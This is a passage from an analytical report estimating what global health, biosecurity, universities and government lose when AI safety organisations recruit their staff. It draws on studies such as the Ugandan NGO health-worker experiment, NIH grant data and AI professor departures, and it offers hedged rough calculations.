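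Layoffs reduce the immediate loss to global health when AI safety organisations recruit from it. An epidemiologist who joins one after losing her job gives up only whatever job she would have found next, which might have been in health or in an office. Health employers that are still hiring can also find better replacements because they have more experienced applicants to choose from. But a move made in 2026 could do more harm by 2029 if funding has returned and experienced people have settled elsewhere, because health programmes may then struggle to spend the money well.

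Some philanthropic money is already returning. Coefficient Giving (2026) raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It called this a one-off surge, but expected philanthropic funding for this kind of programme to increase significantly over the next few years. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported $418 million in grants for 2025, over $400 million by the middle of 2026, and a likely 2026 total near or above $1 billion. One of GiveWell's two main goals for 2026 is to expand its research quickly so it can soon direct much more money.

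This suggests that people who can find and check good grants are becoming scarce. Coefficient Giving raised a related concern in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). It thought a big question would be whether there were enough fundable plans and leaders ready to carry them out, since billions of dollars in new philanthropy might be on the way. The post is partly an appeal for bigger proposals, so it may overstate the shortage.

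Existing organisations can still absorb some very large sums. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million shared with GiveWell, for the Against Malaria Foundation's bed-net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It is unclear how much more spending of this kind is available. In *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), another Forum discussion, a GiveWell employee writing in a personal capacity said that nobody yet knows how GiveWell will behave at such high funding levels, and warned donors against relying on rules of thumb about how much it can absorb.

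A rough calculation shows how much a good analyst could be worth when money is plentiful. Suppose 60 researchers direct $1 billion a year, or about $17 million each, to programmes that save a life for $4,000. If one of them leaves for AI safety, suppose the funder still spends that $17 million, but on programmes that are 10% less effective because nobody had time to look for better ones. The money then saves about 3,750 lives instead of 4,200, so O is over 400 lives a year. If the programmes are only 1% less effective, O is about 40 lives, still twice what the programme manager achieved in the earlier example.

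The 10% is invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. A funder might also hold the money for a year until it finds a new analyst, which would probably waste less than spending it badly. But AI safety funders also want analysts like this. The recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams made a similar claim about AI grantmakers. If both claims are right, persuading a grantmaker to move from global health to AI safety eases a shortage in AI safety and worsens one in global health.

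Charity founders may be hard to replace for the same reason. Programmes that train founders would often rather run a smaller group than admit someone they doubt, so when a good candidate chooses AI safety, a charity may not get started. The shortage seems to be worse in animal welfare than in global health, which attracts more applicants. No one has counted the founders or senior analysts global health has lost to AI safety, although losing one of them could matter more than losing dozens of average recruits.

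These losses would be hard to see in global health as a whole. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* compared the roughly $400 million that effective altruists spent on global health in 2021 with the nearly $70 billion that donors spent on health aid that year, a share of about 0.6%. The organisers of a conference in Boston estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health, which another commenter took to mean 100 to 150 people. If ten of them moved into AI safety, a charity evaluator that employed five of the ten would certainly notice, though a large aid agency wouldn't.

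### When an aid organisation hires the village health worker

The best evidence on what happens when a richer employer takes scarce workers from public health comes from Uganda. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, studied 127 poor rural villages. Around mid-2009, the government tried to recruit volunteers in these villages to visit pregnant women and families with young children, give advice and basic medicines, and refer people to clinics. By May 2010, 73 of the villages had one volunteer each and the other 54 had none.

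In June 2010 a large foreign aid organisation started recruiting people for very similar part-time work in 66 villages. Its workers earned an average of $19 a month by selling products such as soap on their rounds, while the government's volunteers earned nothing. The organisation chose the villages at random, so the researchers could compare them with the 61 it did not enter. They used household surveys from just before the organisation arrived and two and a half years later.

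The organisation hired a worker in nearly every village it entered. Where there was already a government volunteer, it hired that person in about half the villages and someone else in the rest. The table shows the estimated effect of its arrival on infant deaths and on the share of households that had received care from any health worker in the past year.

| Village | Change in households receiving care (percentage points) | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
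|---|---|---|
| No government volunteer before | +33.4 | −83.7 |
| The organisation hired the volunteer | −23.7 | +63.6 |
| The organisation hired someone else | +7.0 | −39.4 |

The gains were large in villages that previously had no health worker, since infant mortality there was about 117 per 1,000 births without the organisation. In villages where it hired the volunteer, infant mortality rose to about the same level as in villages with no health worker.

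That is surprising, since the same person was still supposed to visit the same families. The most likely explanation is how the organisation paid its workers. They earned money by selling products but nothing for providing health care, and a separate survey found they spent only 21% to 37% of their working time on free health services. For someone working 13 hours a week, that is about three to five hours, compared with about ten for government volunteers in similar places. Volunteers who cared most about money were also more likely to apply. The clinics in charge of the volunteers were badly understaffed and mostly didn't replace those who left.

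Across the 73 villages with a volunteer, the organisation's arrival reduced the share of households receiving any care by 13.8 percentage points, or about 23%. The random choice of villages makes this a reliable estimate of cause and effect. The evidence is weaker for the comparison between villages where the organisation hired the volunteer and those where it didn't, because hiring wasn't random. The organisation hired the volunteer more often in smaller villages, which might have differed in other ways that affect infant deaths. The researchers adjusted for village size, wealth and access to clinics, but still called this comparison descriptive.

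In villages without a government volunteer, the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by 5.2 percentage points, from about 89%, and fewer children attended. The researchers had no data on teachers, but suspected that some had taken part-time work with the aid organisation. If they are right, the health programme did some of its damage in schools, which health surveys don't usually cover.

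The organisation probably still did more good than harm. Suppose it hires the volunteer in exactly half of the villages that have one. Infant mortality then rises by about 12 per 1,000 births on average in those villages and falls by about 84 in the others. Weighted by the number of villages, the average is a fall of about 29 per 1,000. This is a new and very rough calculation, which ignores the uncertainty in each estimate and the schooling that children missed. But it suggests that the organisation could have saved many more infants by leaving the volunteers where they were and hiring other people.

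The published version of *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025) puts more emphasis on the supply of skilled workers. Where skilled people were scarce, the NGO often hired the government's worker and public services shrank, but where skilled people were easier to find, it hired a second person and added to what the government provided.

Only some of this carries over to AI safety. An epidemiologist who joins an AI company stops working for her old patients, whereas the Ugandan workers stayed in the village and still gave some care, so the loss may be greater than the study suggests. In other respects it is smaller. A university or aid agency can usually advertise a vacant post, while the Ugandan clinics rarely tried to fill theirs. Some of the harm in Uganda came from the sales commission, which has no obvious equivalent in AI safety.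 Most known AI safety recruits are students or technical workers, few of whom were the only person providing a service to a village. The figure of 64 extra deaths per 1,000 births therefore can't sensibly be applied to doctors who move into AI policy.

The dependence on local supply does carry over. The aid organisation offered the same job in every village, and the results ranged from a large gain to a large loss depending on who was already there and whom it hired. In a related study in another part of Uganda, 29% of the government volunteers who applied to the organisation had no competitor for the job. A field-building programme could check for the same danger by asking a recruit how many qualified people applied for their post when it was last vacant. If only one did, O is probably high.

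Pay explains much of the movement from public services to aid organisations, which often pay far more than governments do. Deserranno and colleagues cite figures from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a financial assistant earned $87 a month in government, $583 at an American aid organisation and $709 at a European one. In Mozambique, aid organisations paid health workers five to twenty times what the public sector did. Global health charities can therefore take the same kind of worker from public services that AI safety might take from the charities.

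People can also give up work without leaving their jobs. *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats* (Terry, 2026) summarises Maria Nagawa's research on officials in Uganda's central government, who work on donors' projects for extra pay alongside their ordinary duties. An additional $10,000 a year in allowances made an official 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project. Officials who got the project they preferred worked harder on it and spent less time on their regular duties. Officials also liked having a say in a project's priorities, but this didn't make them work harder on it. The summary doesn't include the number of hours the government lost.

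Part-time AI safety programmes could cause a similar hidden loss. Someone who spends ten hours a week on a remote fellowship still appears on a health ministry's payroll, so a count of departures would show no loss. The ministry may lose nothing if those hours come out of the person's evenings, but it loses about a quarter of a post if they come out of the working day. The financial incentive would be different, though, because the Ugandan officials received allowances on top of low salaries.

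### How much does biosecurity lose?

Biosecurity is the work of preventing and preparing for dangerous disease outbreaks, including those that people cause by accident or on purpose. There is no agreed count of the people who do this work. If the count includes hospital infection teams, veterinary laboratories and vaccine manufacturers, AI safety could recruit from the workforce for years without making much difference. But effective altruists usually mean only work on pandemics severe enough to threaten civilisation. Far fewer people do that, so a few departures could matter.

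Biosecurity may be particularly likely to lose new people to AI safety because it is a common second choice. In the 2024 survey, 47% of respondents rated it a near-top priority, but only 15% rated it a top priority, less than half the figure for AI risks. Its average rating had also fallen since the previous survey. Most young people who rate both causes highly and are free to choose will probably pick AI. The survey can't confirm this, because people's skills also affect their choice, and a biologist may find it easier to get a job in biosecurity.

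After shifting its focus to AI, 80,000 Hours suggested that somebody could found an organisation to fill the gap in career advice on biosecurity and nuclear security outside their overlap with AI. It still planned to advise on biosecurity in a world with very powerful AI, and was unsure how to treat some borderline topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). A biologist who relies on its advice will therefore hear less about stockpiling protective equipment than about testing AI models on virology.

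The funder Coefficient Giving has announced that it is urgently expanding its work on both AI and biosecurity, because very powerful AI may arrive soon and the world isn't ready. If this funding creates more biosecurity posts than there are qualified people to fill them, each person who leaves the field becomes harder to replace.

People who follow biosecurity disagree about how well it recruits. Some think its field-building was poor for a long time but has started to improve, partly through new fellowships on the overlap between AI and biology. They believe many people could contribute quickly and mainly lack motivation or a clear plan. Others doubt that the methods that worked for AI safety will transfer, and point out that there is no agreed advice on how a young person should enter the field. Both views are impressions rather than measurements. If many capable people need only motivation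 or a plan, a junior researcher who leaves for AI safety is easy to replace. If newcomers can't find a way in, the loss lasts much longer.

Experienced people are harder to replace on either view, partly because a small field depends on them to train everyone else. Suppose biosecurity has six senior researchers who each supervise three fellows a year, and a third of the fellows stay in the field. The field then gains six people a year. If one senior researcher leaves for AI safety, it gains five. After five years it has lost that researcher and five people they would have trained. A field with 600 supervisors could easily share out the departing researcher's three fellows, but the five supervisors left in biosecurity may already have as many as they can manage.

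A small field may also have only one or two people in each speciality. If the only person who understands how companies screen synthetic DNA orders moves into AI governance, colleagues who study ventilation or vaccine manufacturing can't take over, and a project that needs all three kinds of expertise may stop.

However, a small field doesn't always lose much when someone leaves. Universities train many more biologists than biosecurity organisations employ, and some of them would gladly move into biosecurity. If the field has only 50 funded posts and 300 good applicants, it is short of money, and one departure makes room for somebody else. The loss therefore also depends on how many people are ready to take over the particular job, which is probably many for a junior laboratory post and very few for the head of a research programme.

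### Counting people who work on both AI and biology

Some people who move from biosecurity into AI safety continue to work on biological risk. A virologist might leave a pandemic-preparedness laboratory to test whether AI models would help someone make a dangerous virus. Her laboratory loses a researcher, but her move isn't a complete loss to biosecurity.

Dividing the new work according to the harm it prevents avoids both mistakes. Suppose her old job was worth 10 units and her replacement there produces 4, so O is 6. In her new job, N is 9 after replacement, with 5 units from reducing the risk of pandemics and 4 from reducing other risks from AI. Biosecurity loses 6 units and gains 5, a net loss of 1. The rest of AI safety gains 4. The total gain is 3 units, which equals N − O.

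The usual error is to count the 5 units twice. An AI safety programme might claim all 9 units of her new work, while a biosecurity funder subtracts the same 5 units from what it lost when she left, leaving a loss of 1. Together their figures give 9 − 1 = 8 units, nearly three times the true total. How to divide her work is a matter of judgement, but any division avoids the double counting as long as the parts add up to 9.

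Headcounts should also reflect how people divide their time. If the virologist spends half her time on biological risks and half on other work, she should count as half a person in biosecurity and half in AI safety. Counting her as a full-time worker in both fields overstates the combined workforce, while counting her only under AI safety makes biosecurity look as though it has lost a whole person. Her employer's name isn't enough to classify her work, because an AI company may employ biologists who work only on biosecurity, and a biosecurity institute may employ programmers who mostly work on AI.

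A fellowship on AI and biology could fairly easily track whether biosecurity gained or lost from it by recording what each fellow had worked on before and how they divided their time a year later. Biosecurity would have gained if most fellows had come from software and now spent half their time on biological risks. It might have lost more than it gained if most had come from vaccine laboratories, even though they all still worked on biology.

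## What do universities lose when machine learning researchers move into AI safety?

Machine learning, the method behind today's AI systems, is the academic field closest to AI safety, so researchers who switch can often keep using the same skills. Depending on the kind of move, their universities can still lose research on the old topic, teaching and supervision, doctorates that students pause or drop, and the work researchers don't get done while they learn a new area.

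| Move | Research on the old topic | Teaching and supervision | Doctorates | Learning a new area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor changes topic but keeps the post | Stops | Continue | No effect | Slows the professor's research for a while |
| A professor joins a safety organisation | Stops | Stop until the department finds a successor | The professor's students may need a new supervisor | Slows the professor's research for a while |
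| A PhD student does a three-month fellowship and returns | Pauses | Little effect | Finishes about three months late | Takes up part of the fellowship |
| A PhD student takes a safety job for good | Stops | Any teaching by the student stops | Remains unfinished | Slows the student's first year or so in the job |

No one seems to have measured what universities lose when researchers move into AI safety. The nearest evidence is about biomedical scientists, professors who left for AI companies, and engineers on government projects.

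### The price of changing subject

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves. It also sets aside $2 million to $3 million at a time for competitions on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used the NIH's data on who applied to estimate that it takes a lot of money to change the direction of a scientist's work even slightly.

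According to *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), by Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers, a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is more than any of the NIH's usual grants provide. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the similarity between a competition's topic and a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the money on offer. Being in the top 1% for similarity raised the chance of applying by about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

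This suggests that a safety fellowship paying a few thousand dollars a month won't persuade many established researchers to change topics for the money. Those who accept will mostly be people who already wanted to move or already worked on something close to AI safety. Many of them would have moved anyway, so the fellowship will cause little of the loss to their old topics.

An early version of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to change direction modestly took an extra $1 million a year, twice what the Center for AI Safety assumed for its hypothetical scientist. At that price the scientist would produce only about 84 QARYs per $1 million, far fewer than the student group, even if the research they gave up was worth nothing. The comparison is rough because an NIH grant pays for a whole laboratory's staff and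 equipment, and a machine learning researcher may need much less.

Myers's estimates also don't measure how much research the scientists lost by changing direction. A scientist may ask for a lot of money to switch because they like their present topic or have a laboratory equipped for it. Someone who moves because they are worried about AI may not need extra money, but they still have to learn the new subject. The loss of output could therefore be larger or smaller than the money scientists ask for would suggest.

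Suppose a researcher produces 10 units a year on an old topic and, after moving to AI safety, produces 3 units in the first year, 6 in the second and 10 a year after that. The researcher loses 7 + 4 = 11 units of output, a little over a year's work, while learning the new area. If a funder estimates N from what the researcher actually produces in AI safety, the estimate already reflects this loss, and subtracting it would count it twice.

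Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four or five years. A safety grant might likewise redirect an established professor for only a few years, in which case the old topic would lose, and AI safety would gain, only a few years of work.

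The 2020 paper adds that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because more productive scientists apply for them. These scientists' productivity would raise both O and N.

### Research money that raises pay

If a funder pays for more AI safety research, some of the money may go to people who would have done the research anyway. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists barely changes with pay. When the American government spends more, much of the increase therefore goes to higher wages.

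Goolsbee tested this with survey data on the pay of scientists and engineers. Government research spending raised their pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the study, notes that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the same rises. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If a similar error applied to a safety programme that claimed 100 extra years of research, the true figure would be between 67 and 77.

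The old fields would lose less too. Suppose a funder has $10 million a year and expects to hire 50 researchers at $200,000 each. If competition for them raises the salary to $250,000, it can hire only 40, so ten people stay where they were. But universities hiring similar researchers also have to pay more. Goolsbee found that government spending crowds out private research by raising wages, even at firms that get no federal money. Calculating O for individual recruits would leave out this cost, because it falls on employers who may not have lost anybody.

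It is unclear how much of this applies to AI safety. Goolsbee studied very large government budgets, whereas AI safety grants are small compared with what AI companies spend on staff. These grants probably have little effect on the pay of machine learning researchers in general, but they could have more effect on the pay of the few hundred people who already have experience in technical safety work.

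Fellowships could avoid some of the problem by training new researchers. The economist Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2000) that American policy had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities could supply more of them. A fellowship that turns a software engineer into a researcher adds to the supply, while one that hires new machine learning PhDs competes with universities for people who were already going to be researchers.

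### Students who arrive after the professor has gone

There is better evidence about the effect on teaching, because AI companies have been hiring professors for years. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that when AI professors leave a university, its students later create fewer AI startups and raise less money for them.

In the 2022 manuscript of the study, Gofman and Jin identified 211 professors at North American universities who fully or partly left their universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded AI startups. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2018. Gofman and Jin also studied 504 AI startup founders who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. They compared universities that lost a larger share of their AI professors with those that lost a smaller share,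 controlling for fixed differences between universities, changes over time and each department's ranking.

Where the share of tenured professors leaving was one standard deviation higher, nearly 5% fewer graduates founded startups. Their startups also raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding. These effects came from professors who left four to six years before the students graduated. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors. Gofman and Jin favour the explanation that students who enrolled after a professor left never learned what that professor would have taught them.

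The professors didn't leave at random, so something else could have caused both the departures and the decline in startups. Gofman and Jin tested several possibilities and found that universities that lost professors attracted no fewer PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships, and that their graduates founded as many startups in other areas of information technology. A local economic decline is also an unlikely cause, since 87% of the AI founders started their companies outside their university's city.

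The loss is small for any one university. An average university in the study produced only 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% reduction means about one fewer founder every thirty years. But founders are a small minority of a professor's students, and the study doesn't measure what the other students would have done with better teaching.

For a safety fellowship, the delay matters most. A head of department could say a year after a professor left whether the post was still vacant, but the effect on students might not appear for another three to five years. The study also suggests that recruiting tenured professors does more damage than recruiting junior ones, and fellowships mostly recruit people who are more junior still. The study doesn't show whether a part-time move would protect students, because Gofman and Jin counted the 70 of 211 professors who kept a university post together with those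 who left completely.

### Can the department find a successor?

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that in 2025 computing departments filled 78% of the assistant professor posts they tried to fill, 57% of the associate professor posts and 72% of the full professor posts. If a department has the same chance of success every year, failed searches would delay replacing a full professor by about five months on average and an associate professor by about nine, on top of the normal hiring time.

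Departments could usually find someone they wanted to hire. Among those with an unfilled post, 46% said the main reason was that candidates had turned down their offers, and only 21% said they couldn't find a qualified candidate. Most of the losses departments reported were retirements and moves to other universities. When a department replaces a professor who has gone into AI safety, the successor may therefore leave a vacancy at another university, and so on until a department hires a new PhD.

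Losing a teacher may matter less now than when CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* warned that American departments didn't have enough staff to meet demand for AI teaching, because there are fewer students to teach. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers PhD-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada, found that among departments reporting in both years, total enrolment fell by 24.9% on master's courses and 3.1% on bachelor's courses. But the number of tenure-track professors also fell, by 6.6% for assistant professors and 5.4% for full professors. Experts interviewed for *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) still found it hard to compete with industry for staff, and turnover left the remaining teachers with more to do.

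These figures cover all of computing. AI professors may be harder to replace than the average, because companies want them more.

### Doctorates

There is very little evidence on how often people interrupt a PhD to work on AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn and at least one other MATS participant paused a PhD or planned to, but nobody seems to have counted such cases.

When a doctoral student leaves for AI safety, the university's loss depends on how far along the student is. If the student leaves in the first few months, the university can give the place to another applicant the next year. A student who leaves in the fourth year has used the supervisor's time and the funding, and may have results that nobody else can write up. If a safety organisation let that student start a year later, it would lose a year of their work, but the university would keep nearly all the benefit of the doctorate.

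The loss to universities also depends on what the student would have done after finishing. Stanford HAI, the research institute that publishes the annual AI Index, reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% into academia. If safety organisations hired ten typical new PhDs, they would take about six from companies and three from universities. The recruits probably aren't typical, since people who accept a non-profit salary may be more likely than average to have chosen academia. Even so, the recruit would often have gone to an AI company rather than a university.

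Only some of the three would have become professors, but those who did could account for most of the loss, especially in a model like the Center for AI Safety's, which counts a professor as ten scientists.

### AI safety and AI companies

No one has published a count of the academics who move into AI safety each year. The field grew by about 230 full-time posts a year between 2022 and 2025, by the detailed count, and only some of the people who filled them came from universities.

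AI companies recruit far more machine learning researchers than AI safety does. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new PhDs now go straight into industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that all of the growth went to academia. It also says industry's share stayed flat, but *AI in Academia*, a blog post about the report, says that share fell from 77% to 62.75%. The two accounts agree if the report means the number of people going into industry. For every 100 new PhDs in 2022, 77 went into industry. By 2024 there were 122, of whom about 77 did.

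The same percentages limit how many new AI PhDs independent safety organisations could be hiring. Only 5.7% of the 2024 graduates went somewhere other than industry or academia, a category that includes government. If non-profit organisations are also in this category, they hired at most that share. The figures don't show how many graduates joined safety teams at AI companies or safety groups in universities, because those jobs count as industry and academia.

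AI safety probably accounts for a small part of the movement out of universities. A university that loses its only specialist in medical imaging to a safety institute still loses the same research as if the specialist had gone to Google. But some of the academics who join safety institutes would have left for a company anyway, so AI safety isn't responsible for all of these losses.

### Researchers who stay in a university

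Many researchers can work on AI safety without leaving academia. A professor who switches from image recognition to adversarial robustness may keep the same students, teach the same courses and publish at the same conferences. The university loses little except the time the professor spends learning the new area.

This is a good reply to the worry that AI safety is emptying universities, but it doesn't account for the research the professor gives up. If the professor had been working on software that detects tumours, patients lose that research even if the professor stays at a university. You could count the move as no loss to academia and still include the loss to medicine in O.

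A change of topic could also make AI research less varied. *Towards Industrial Convergence* discusses studies which found that AI research, particularly research involving companies, increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies' safety research tends to focus on aligning and testing models before release, with less attention to problems such as bias once people are using them.

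When an academic who studies bias in hospital software switches to alignment, there may be few other people to take over the old topic. The switch may also add little if companies already employ many alignment researchers. But an academic can publish test results that a company would prefer to keep private, so the new work could still be valuable. Much less is lost when a researcher leaves a crowded topic, such as improving scores on a popular image-recognition test.

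### Is the lost research good or bad?

People disagree about whether it is bad for universities to produce less machine learning research. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous may think some of this research does more harm than good, because it makes AI systems more powerful before anyone knows how to control them. They would see a researcher leaving that work as a benefit. Someone who expects the same research to produce better medicines or weather forecasts would see the departure as a loss.

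Suppose a recruit's old research was worth 4 units to medicine and science, after subtracting what their replacement contributes, and that N is 10. The result depends on how much harm the research would have done by speeding up dangerous AI.

| Harm from faster AI progress | O | N − O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | −6 | 16 |

There don't seem to be any published estimates of the harm for typical academic research, and people who disagree about it can reasonably value the same move very differently.

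Academic research may no longer have much effect on the most powerful systems. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports that 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, and that the American government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, while Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. If academics now contribute little to these systems, their research does little harm of this kind, and moving them into AI safety prevents little of it. But the ideas behind generative AI first appeared in universities, and a single new method could matter more than many ordinary papers.

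The answer will also vary by topic. Research on training large models with less computing power could speed up AI progress a lot, whereas developing software to count cells in microscope images probably won't. People doing these two kinds of work might have the same job title in the same department, so a programme estimating O would have to record what its recruits had been working on.

Universities lose less when a recruit to AI safety is easy to replace, but the move also prevents less of any harm the recruit's old research would have done. If someone else would do 90% of the same research, removing the recruit prevents only a tenth of the harm. A field-builder can't call recruits easy to replace when their old research was useful and then claim a large benefit from removing them when it was dangerous.

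The view that the research is harmful also implies, oddly, that if O is −6, persuading the researcher to take up birdwatching would do 6 units of good, even though N would be zero. Some people who fear rapid progress would accept this. But they should then be just as pleased when a fellowship recruit leaves AI safety for birdwatching, provided the recruit doesn't return to the old research.

The same disagreement applies to teaching. The startups in Gofman and Jin's study worked on cybersecurity, oil and gas, and early detection of breast cancer, among other things. Someone who wants slower AI progress might be glad that students founded fewer of them. But AI safety also recruits from the students these professors would have taught, so taking a good teacher out of a university could slow AI companies a little and leave AI safety with fewer capable applicants six years later.

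A funder who is unsure might give equal weight to O = 4 and O = −6, for an average of −1. That is close to the zero in the Center for AI Safety's simple example, but the average doesn't show that the two values differ by 10 units, which is as much as N.

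## Does AI safety recruitment take people from government or send them there?

Field-building takes some people out of university departments, but it also puts people into government. Fellowships pay technical experts to work for agencies and legislators, and governments have set up institutes that hire AI safety researchers. Officials also leave for think tanks, non-profits and AI companies. Programmes and employers publish figures on how many people join government, but nobody seems to have counted how many leave, so we can't tell whether government gains or loses people overall.

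### Fellowships that place people in government

The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in American federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, reported in a job advert that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was placing another 35 in 2026. TechCongress, which runs a broader fellowship, reports in *Where They're Serving* that it placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026.

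Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, so the agency or congressional office gets a full-time worker without paying for one. The 2027 salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints the call for applications.

Some people doubt that this benefits the government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who sees a conflict of interest when people with ties to the AI industry help write AI laws. Horizon has replied that it doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. If the critic is right, a year of a fellow's work is worth less to the public than a year of an ordinary official's.

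Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in "policy and government", which probably includes think tanks. Some of them would have taken such jobs anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that every fellow interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers.

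Better evidence comes from four other American fellowships, none of them about AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 fellows and finalists for up to 19 years. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but didn't become fellows, so they had probably wanted government work about as much as the fellows had. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap narrowed over time but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. Of the finalists, 57% also worked in government at some point.

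If Horizon has the same effect, about 30% of its fellows would be in government in the first year because of the programme. That would be about 35 extra people among its 115 or so fellows, rather than the 100 or so that the 90% figure might suggest. The number could be lower, because agencies can hire fellows directly at the end of some of the programmes in the study. It could be higher, since few AI specialists may apply for government jobs unprompted. The finalists were also not a random sample, and selectors may have rejected them for reasons that affected their later careers.

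The finalists' jobs also show what fellows might have done instead. Finalists were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consultancy and law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. Education and academia made up nearly half of the combined difference, so a fellowship that strengthens government probably does so partly by drawing people away from universities. MATS could make the same comparison with its rejected applicants.

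Horizon has also recruited doctors, lawyers and engineers. A hospital loses as much when a doctor leaves for a Senate committee as when the doctor leaves for a safety institute. The Center for AI Safety's model gives policy work no value and would leave out both the hospital's loss and the committee's gain.

### Governments as employers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models and researches ways to make them safer. It has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advert *Director AISI*. AISI says on its website that its leaders previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. It also says that many of its policy and operations staff came from the prime minister's office, the national security services and private companies, but not how many came from each.

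The people from OpenAI and Oxford were new to government, but those from GCHQ were not, and some of the moves at AISI have been entirely within government. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former head of AI, took over from Oliver Ilott, whom the government had promoted to a more senior AI post in the department that houses AISI. GCHQ may have lost something when Beaumont left, but the government still employed him, so counting him only as a recruit to AI safety would wrongly imply that the British state had lost an official.

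Pay at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is an official measure of how much more the government offers to attract AI researchers. The figures below come from AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Allowance as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | 63–88% |
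| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | 79–101% |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | 70–87% |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | 68–81% |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 94% |

Someone on the base salary alone would earn between half and three-fifths as much as a researcher at the same level. The gap reflects what other employers offer AI researchers, and doesn't show that the researcher's work is worth nearly twice as much to the public. A funder who used salaries to estimate O would underestimate the loss when an experienced official leaves. AI companies may still pay much more than AISI does, and the allowance doesn't show how much more.

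The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). There doesn't seem to be a published headcount. Even so, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including a former alignment lead at OpenAI.

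CAISI's directors haven't stayed long. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, Collin Burns, to resign within days of his arrival, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites an earlier newspaper report. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official indicated the appointment had always been temporary. By contrast, AISI asked candidates for its director's post to expect to stay for at least three years, though this isn't binding.

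If a recruit can't get their old job back, the old employer can lose a full career of their work, even if they stay in the new job for only a few days. AISI takes some staff on secondment, meaning another employer lends them for a fixed period. This protects both the recruit and the old employer, provided the recruit goes back.

### Why an official can be expensive to lose

Suppose an agency pays an official $130,000 a year for work worth 10 units a year, and she leaves for an AI safety non-profit. Federal hiring takes an average of 98 days, more than twice as long as in the private sector, according to Linos and colleagues. If her post is empty that long, the agency's budget shows a saving of about $35,000 in salary but not the 2.7 units of lost work. If her replacement does half as much work in the first year, the agency loses another 5 units. In total, it loses about nine months of her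 work.

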